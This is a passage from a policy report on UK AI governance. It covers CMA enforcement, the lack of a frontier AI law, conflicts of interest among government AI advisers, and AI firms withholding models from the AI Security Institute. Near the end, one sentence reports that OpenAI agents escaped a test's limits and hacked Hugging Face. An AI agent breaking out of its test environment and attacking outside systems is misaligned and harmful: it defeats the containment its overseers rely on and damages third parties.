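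None of this shows that Amazon or any other company shaped the CMA's decisions. Ministers openly chose to put growth first, and voters can hold them to account for it. But the Committee's recommendation faces a difficulty because both governments had given the CMA the job of protecting competition, and one of them then replaced the CMA's chair with a former executive of a company the CMA might have to regulate.

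### What the CMA has done about AI

The CMA has so far used its strongest powers on older markets that AI companies depend on. It designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms in October 2025. In July 2026, the CMA wrote to Baroness Keeley, by then chair of the Lords Committee, that it had also imposed requirements on Google's search business. Google had to rank results fairly, let users transfer their search data to other authorised companies, and meet a separate requirement about publishers. On mobile platforms, the CMA was still relying on commitments about app stores. The requirements on Google make it hard to argue that the CMA has stopped enforcing the Act against American companies altogether.

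In September, Koopman (2026) reported in *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans* that the planned search rules would not guarantee ChatGPT and other AI assistants a place on the screens where users choose a search engine. A guaranteed place would have weakened Google's hold on search, but much of the benefit might have gone to OpenAI, itself one of the largest AI developers.

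The CMA has dealt with AI products directly in its consumer protection work. In 2026 it published guidance on how businesses that use AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, can comply with consumer law. It also joined the data protection, financial and communications regulators in writing to ministers about these agents. When Meta then launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) announced that the ordinary rules applied, so Meta must describe the product clearly and offer fair terms. These rules protect the people who use Muse, but they do not make it easier for a small company to compete with Meta.

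### The missing law on frontier AI

As of early December 2026, the UK had no law dedicated to frontier AI (the most advanced models). The Committee had wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models but advised against extensive legislation. Donelan said in April 2024 that the government would not rush to legislate before it understood the risks. In November 2024, after Labour took office, Kyle said that a bill would come the following year. In October 2026, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government, now under Andy Burnham, was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

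The government did propose a narrower power on 19 October, when it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment was meant to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happened and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly, writing that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The government planned to settle details later through secondary legislation and consultation with industry, which would give companies another chance to influence what the power meant in practice.

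On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the successor to Byrne's committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs concluded that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance", and identified ten gaps. The government had no statutory right of access to models, no power to stop a dangerous release and no requirement for companies to report incidents. AISI depended on voluntary cooperation, so it had no guarantee of seeing a model before release. The MPs' recommendations included a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

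Reynolds, again business secretary, rejected a new frontier AI law on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, reported that Reynolds also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. He mainly feared that Britain might lose access to the best models if it regulated. Officials also worried that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American systems. Byrne maintained that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

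The risk Reynolds described is real, but the evidence for its size is limited. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7% of model releases reached the UK later than the United States or not at all, compared with 11% for the European Union. The EU has a comprehensive AI law and the UK does not, so even if that law explained the whole difference, it would account for four releases in every hundred. Those four might include the most important models, and companies might abandon Britain more quickly than the much larger European market. But if ministers refuse to legislate because companies might withhold their models, those companies gain influence over the law without lobbying for it.

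## Conflicts of interest and reliance on AI companies, 2024 to 2026

The Committee had more success with disclosure than with competition, because DSIT began publishing advisers' interests in October 2024.

### The published declarations

Matt Clifford, a technology investor on AISI's advisory board, led the review behind the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan in the summer of 2024. On 12 September, someone asked DSIT for his and Saul Klein's declarations of interests under the Freedom of Information Act. The requester described both men as shareholders in Faculty, an AI company, who also held positions in the department or its agencies.

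The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said in its *Response* (2024), dated 10 October, that it had published Clifford's declaration that day because of the "wider public interest" in it. Klein's declaration was already in DSIT's annual report. DSIT withheld the value of the shareholdings as personal data. It could not say how many potential conflicts it had identified in Clifford's work on the plan because it kept no total.

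Four days later DSIT opened a public collection, *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024), and on 18 October it added Hogarth's declaration. The Lords Committee wrote to Munby again on 29 October. The dates suggest that the freedom of information request directly prompted at least Clifford's declaration, though a year of letters from the Committee may have made it harder for DSIT to refuse.

Hogarth started on 12 June 2023, so the Committee's six-month deadline would have fallen on 12 December, and DSIT missed it by ten months. The Committee proposed the deadline only in February 2024, so holding the department to it is a little unfair. Even if the six months had started on the day of the Committee's report, though, DSIT would have missed the deadline by 11 weeks.

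The declaration was much more specific than the Committee had asked for. DSIT named four investments directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth had sold his shares in the first three and in Faculty, which DSIT had not considered in scope. He had arranged to gain nothing personally from his Stability AI shares. He had given evidence beside Stability AI's head of public policy at the Committee's first hearing, before DSIT named the company as one of his conflicts.

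DSIT also set the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023. If a holding was worth £100,000 when Hogarth took the job and £300,000 when he sold it, he would receive £100,000, so he could not profit from anything the taskforce did to raise a company's value. The fixed price weakens DSIT's case for keeping the arrangements secret, because it leaves buyers less to bargain over.

Under the declaration, Hogarth would also take no part in decisions by his firm, Plural, to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope, which answered Stowell's question about the firm. The declaration gave no dates for his own sales, so the public still cannot tell whether he completed them within six months.

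Clifford's declaration listed about 40 direct shareholdings and six private funds. When he became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025, he agreed to make no new investments in AI companies and to stay out of all public procurement decisions, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. He also undertook to sell his Faculty shares as soon as he reasonably could. If he still held them after six months, he and the department were to decide what to do next. He had sold them by late February.

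The list was long but incomplete. In January 2025 the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale reported, in *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, that Clifford had sat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund focused on AI, while he was writing the action plan. He had apparently told DSIT about the role, but the department did not include it in his public register. Clifford said that the position was unpaid and that he had attended no board meetings and given no advice on any AI company.

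DSIT had also left out the investments of Entrepreneur First, the venture capital firm Clifford co-founded, apparently because it considered them commercially sensitive. The firm held one of these investments, a stake of about 12% in Accurx, for Clifford and other investors. Accurx had earned at least £27 million in four years by selling software to the National Health Service. Clifford said he had never been involved in any health policy related to its work.

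On 21 January 2025 a minister told Parliament that Matt Clifford had declared his interests and agreed mitigations, and that "these are published on gov.uk" (Clark, 2025, *Matt Clifford*). *Revealed*, by the newsletter Democracy for Sale, reports that the newsletter later obtained a fuller list through another freedom of information request, and that it covered almost 500 technology firms. Many of these interests may have been small or indirect, but the department had chosen which ones to publish.

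The declarations also show that these advisers' business interests overlapped closely. Hogarth and Clifford had both invested in Faculty, as had Klein according to the request. Clifford owned shares in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chaired. None of this is improper, but selling shares does not address the Committee's earlier warning about a narrow pool of private-sector expertise.

The 2026 declaration for Suzanne Ashman contains far less information. Ashman, who previously worked in venture capital, is the managing partner of Sovereign AI, the government's AI investment fund. The fund came out of Clifford's action plan and has £500 million, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. She chairs the committee that approves individual investments up to a set limit, so a start-up's prospects may depend directly on her decisions.

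Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) has only two sentences about Ashman's interests, and neither names an interest or a company. According to the declaration, she recuses herself where a real or perceived conflict might arise, and she agreed the mitigations with the permanent secretary. The AI minister had given Parliament much the same answer in May (Narayan (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*), adding that ministers had no part in choosing her because she is a civil servant. Keeping ministers out protects the appointment from political favouritism, but a company that the fund has turned down still cannot learn from these statements whether Ashman had a stake in a competitor.

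DSIT published the declaration in August, about three months after Narayan's answer, which was much quicker than it had been with Hogarth. Hogarth's late declaration was far more informative, however, so a department can evidently meet the Committee's deadline while disclosing very little about the mitigations.

### Jobs after government

Declarations cover the interests that people bring into public office, while the Business Appointment Rules cover the jobs that ministers, civil servants and special advisers take after they leave. In 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, the body that then advised on the most senior cases, considered two moves to Anthropic.

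The first was by Lord Booth-Smith, who had been chief of staff at 10 Downing Street and was joining the company's external affairs team. In its *Advice Letter* (June 2025), the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments considered whether the job might look like a reward for something he had done in office, and thought this risk was limited. His only contact with Anthropic had been a meeting in May 2023 between the Prime Minister and the heads of three AI companies, which he said he had attended without speaking. What he knew about government policy was over eleven months old, and a new government had since taken office.

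They were more worried about influence. Anthropic had signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in February 2025 and was promoting its services to departments. So for two years from his last day in government, Booth-Smith could not lobby the UK government for Anthropic, advise the company on government bids or contracts, or otherwise engage with the government on its behalf, although officials could still approach him.

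Rishi Sunak's case was more delicate because, as Prime Minister, he had announced AISI, which tests Anthropic's models, and introduced the digital markets legislation that the CMA now uses. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025), updated in October, covered his part-time job as a senior adviser to Anthropic. It found no decision of his that was specific to the company and no one-to-one meeting with it. Sunak said the role was like working in an internal think tank and that he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had set up with his wife. The committee limited his role to strategy, macroeconomics and geopolitics, and told him not to initiate any contact with the government for Anthropic.

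These conditions are fairly strict, but the two years run from the day a person leaves office, not the day they join the company. Sunak had already been out of office for 14 months, so his restrictions had about ten months left. Both men's restrictions expired in July 2026, except the ban on using privileged information, which has no end date. Parliament's rules against paid lobbying still apply to Sunak as an MP and to Booth-Smith as a peer.

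Enforcement is weak. The letters call the propriety of an appointment the applicant's "personal responsibility", and the Advisory Committee relied on Anthropic's written promise to comply. In an earlier case, the Committee reported to the Cabinet Office that Esther McVey, a former minister, had started presenting on GB News without first asking for advice. The minister responsible for the rules agreed that she had not followed them (True, in *Correspondence from Lord True, Cabinet Office*), so the government, not the independent advisers, made the final judgement. In October 2025 the government closed the Advisory Committee. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over advice to former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over advice to senior officials and special advisers.

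### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford planned to stay in public office when he joined Anthropic. Since 2022 he had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he intended to take the job, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). They assessed whether he could stay at ARIA and in August settled on mitigations, which the department's interim permanent secretary agreed to. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and there would be safeguards against the company using what he learned as chair.

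The news became public on 2 September. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, Clifford was to be managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to be managed by recusal.

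Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* that he did not want the new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work". At the request of Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, he agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

ARIA and Anthropic both defended the original plan. ARIA said the department had formally reviewed it and agreed robust mitigations. ARIA had a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers, but Anthropic said Clifford had neither seen nor taken part in the commercial discussions between them. It said ARIA's executives had handled those discussions behind an "ethical wall" with outside lawyers. The Next Web noted that nobody had alleged any impropriety by Clifford.

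Some critics were more concerned about what Clifford knew than about ARIA. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy into a company can weaken the state's position when it later argues for caution. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, complained that British start-ups would now compete against the man meant to champion them. Neither objection depends on his being chair of ARIA, so his resignation did not resolve them.

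Byrne wrote to Reynolds on the day of the announcement. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked whether the government would publish its assessment and review its rules on moves between senior policy roles and large technology companies. He was also annoyed that the department had not told his committee about the resignation.

McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September and set out the safeguards for Clifford's last weeks. ARIA and Anthropic could not agree any partnerships during that time. Clifford had to stay out of decisions that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, and could not use his position to raise its profile or help its fundraising. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on any use of these measures. McDonald had also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's handling of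 conflicts. His account was fuller than the one Munby had given of Hogarth's mitigations in 2023, and it came much sooner. But McDonald only summarised the August assessment and did not answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal to resolve.

### What recusal can cover

Recusal works well when people can recognise the conflicted decision in advance. If ARIA had to choose between Anthropic's model and a competitor's, Clifford could leave the room while the rest of the board decided.

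For much of a chair's work, it is harder to decide when he should step aside. Suppose ARIA considered funding a chip that would halve the cost of running AI models. Anthropic would benefit, but so would its competitors, so a rule against disproportionate benefit might allow Clifford to take part. He would then know about the chip before it became public. The confidentiality rule would forbid him to tell Anthropic, but he could not forget it when colleagues asked for his views on a related matter, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it had influenced him. Under a broader rule, a chair who left every discussion that might affect an AI company would miss much of what ARIA does.

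Hogarth's conflicts were easier to manage because he could sell his shares, whereas an employee has an interest in the employer for as long as the job lasts. The department had some reason for its approach, since part-time chairs often have other work, and a government that refused anyone with a possible conflict would lose people who understand the technology. But the arrangement looks odd beside the advice on Booth-Smith. He could not contact the government on Anthropic's behalf for two years after leaving government, yet the department had been willing to let Clifford work for the company while chairing a public agency.

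Recusal also cannot change advice that someone has already given. Clifford wrote the action plan in 2024, two years before he joined Anthropic, and the government accepted all 50 of its recommendations. There is no evidence that he had a job there in mind. If the plan relied on assumptions that technology investors share, the outside critics and red teams that the Committee proposed would have had to challenge them while he was writing it.

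### Access to the companies' models

In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah also asked about safety testing. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She wanted to know what companies had to report after such an incident, and whether the government still considered their voluntary commitments sufficient.

On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI. This was the first time AISI had been absent from the pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic's 2025 memorandum with the government included work with AISI on evaluating models, but it was not binding.

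On 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to share a model for the second time in a month and that OpenAI might also withhold one. By then, the American government wanted to review new models from both companies before AISI tested them (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In June, it had refused a British request for an exemption from a ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models (Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). On 11 October, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cited reports that the White House had changed its mind and would let British officials test advanced American models again.

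The second refusal probably had more to do with the White House than with Anthropic's own wishes, so it may not have been simply a case of a company avoiding scrutiny. AISI had no legal right to insist in either case. This gives the companies some influence over the institute even if they never try to use it, because staff who need early access to the next model have a reason to criticise the current one less. There is no evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this purpose. A statutory right of access would reduce the temptation, but it would not guarantee access if the American government ordered its companies to refuse.
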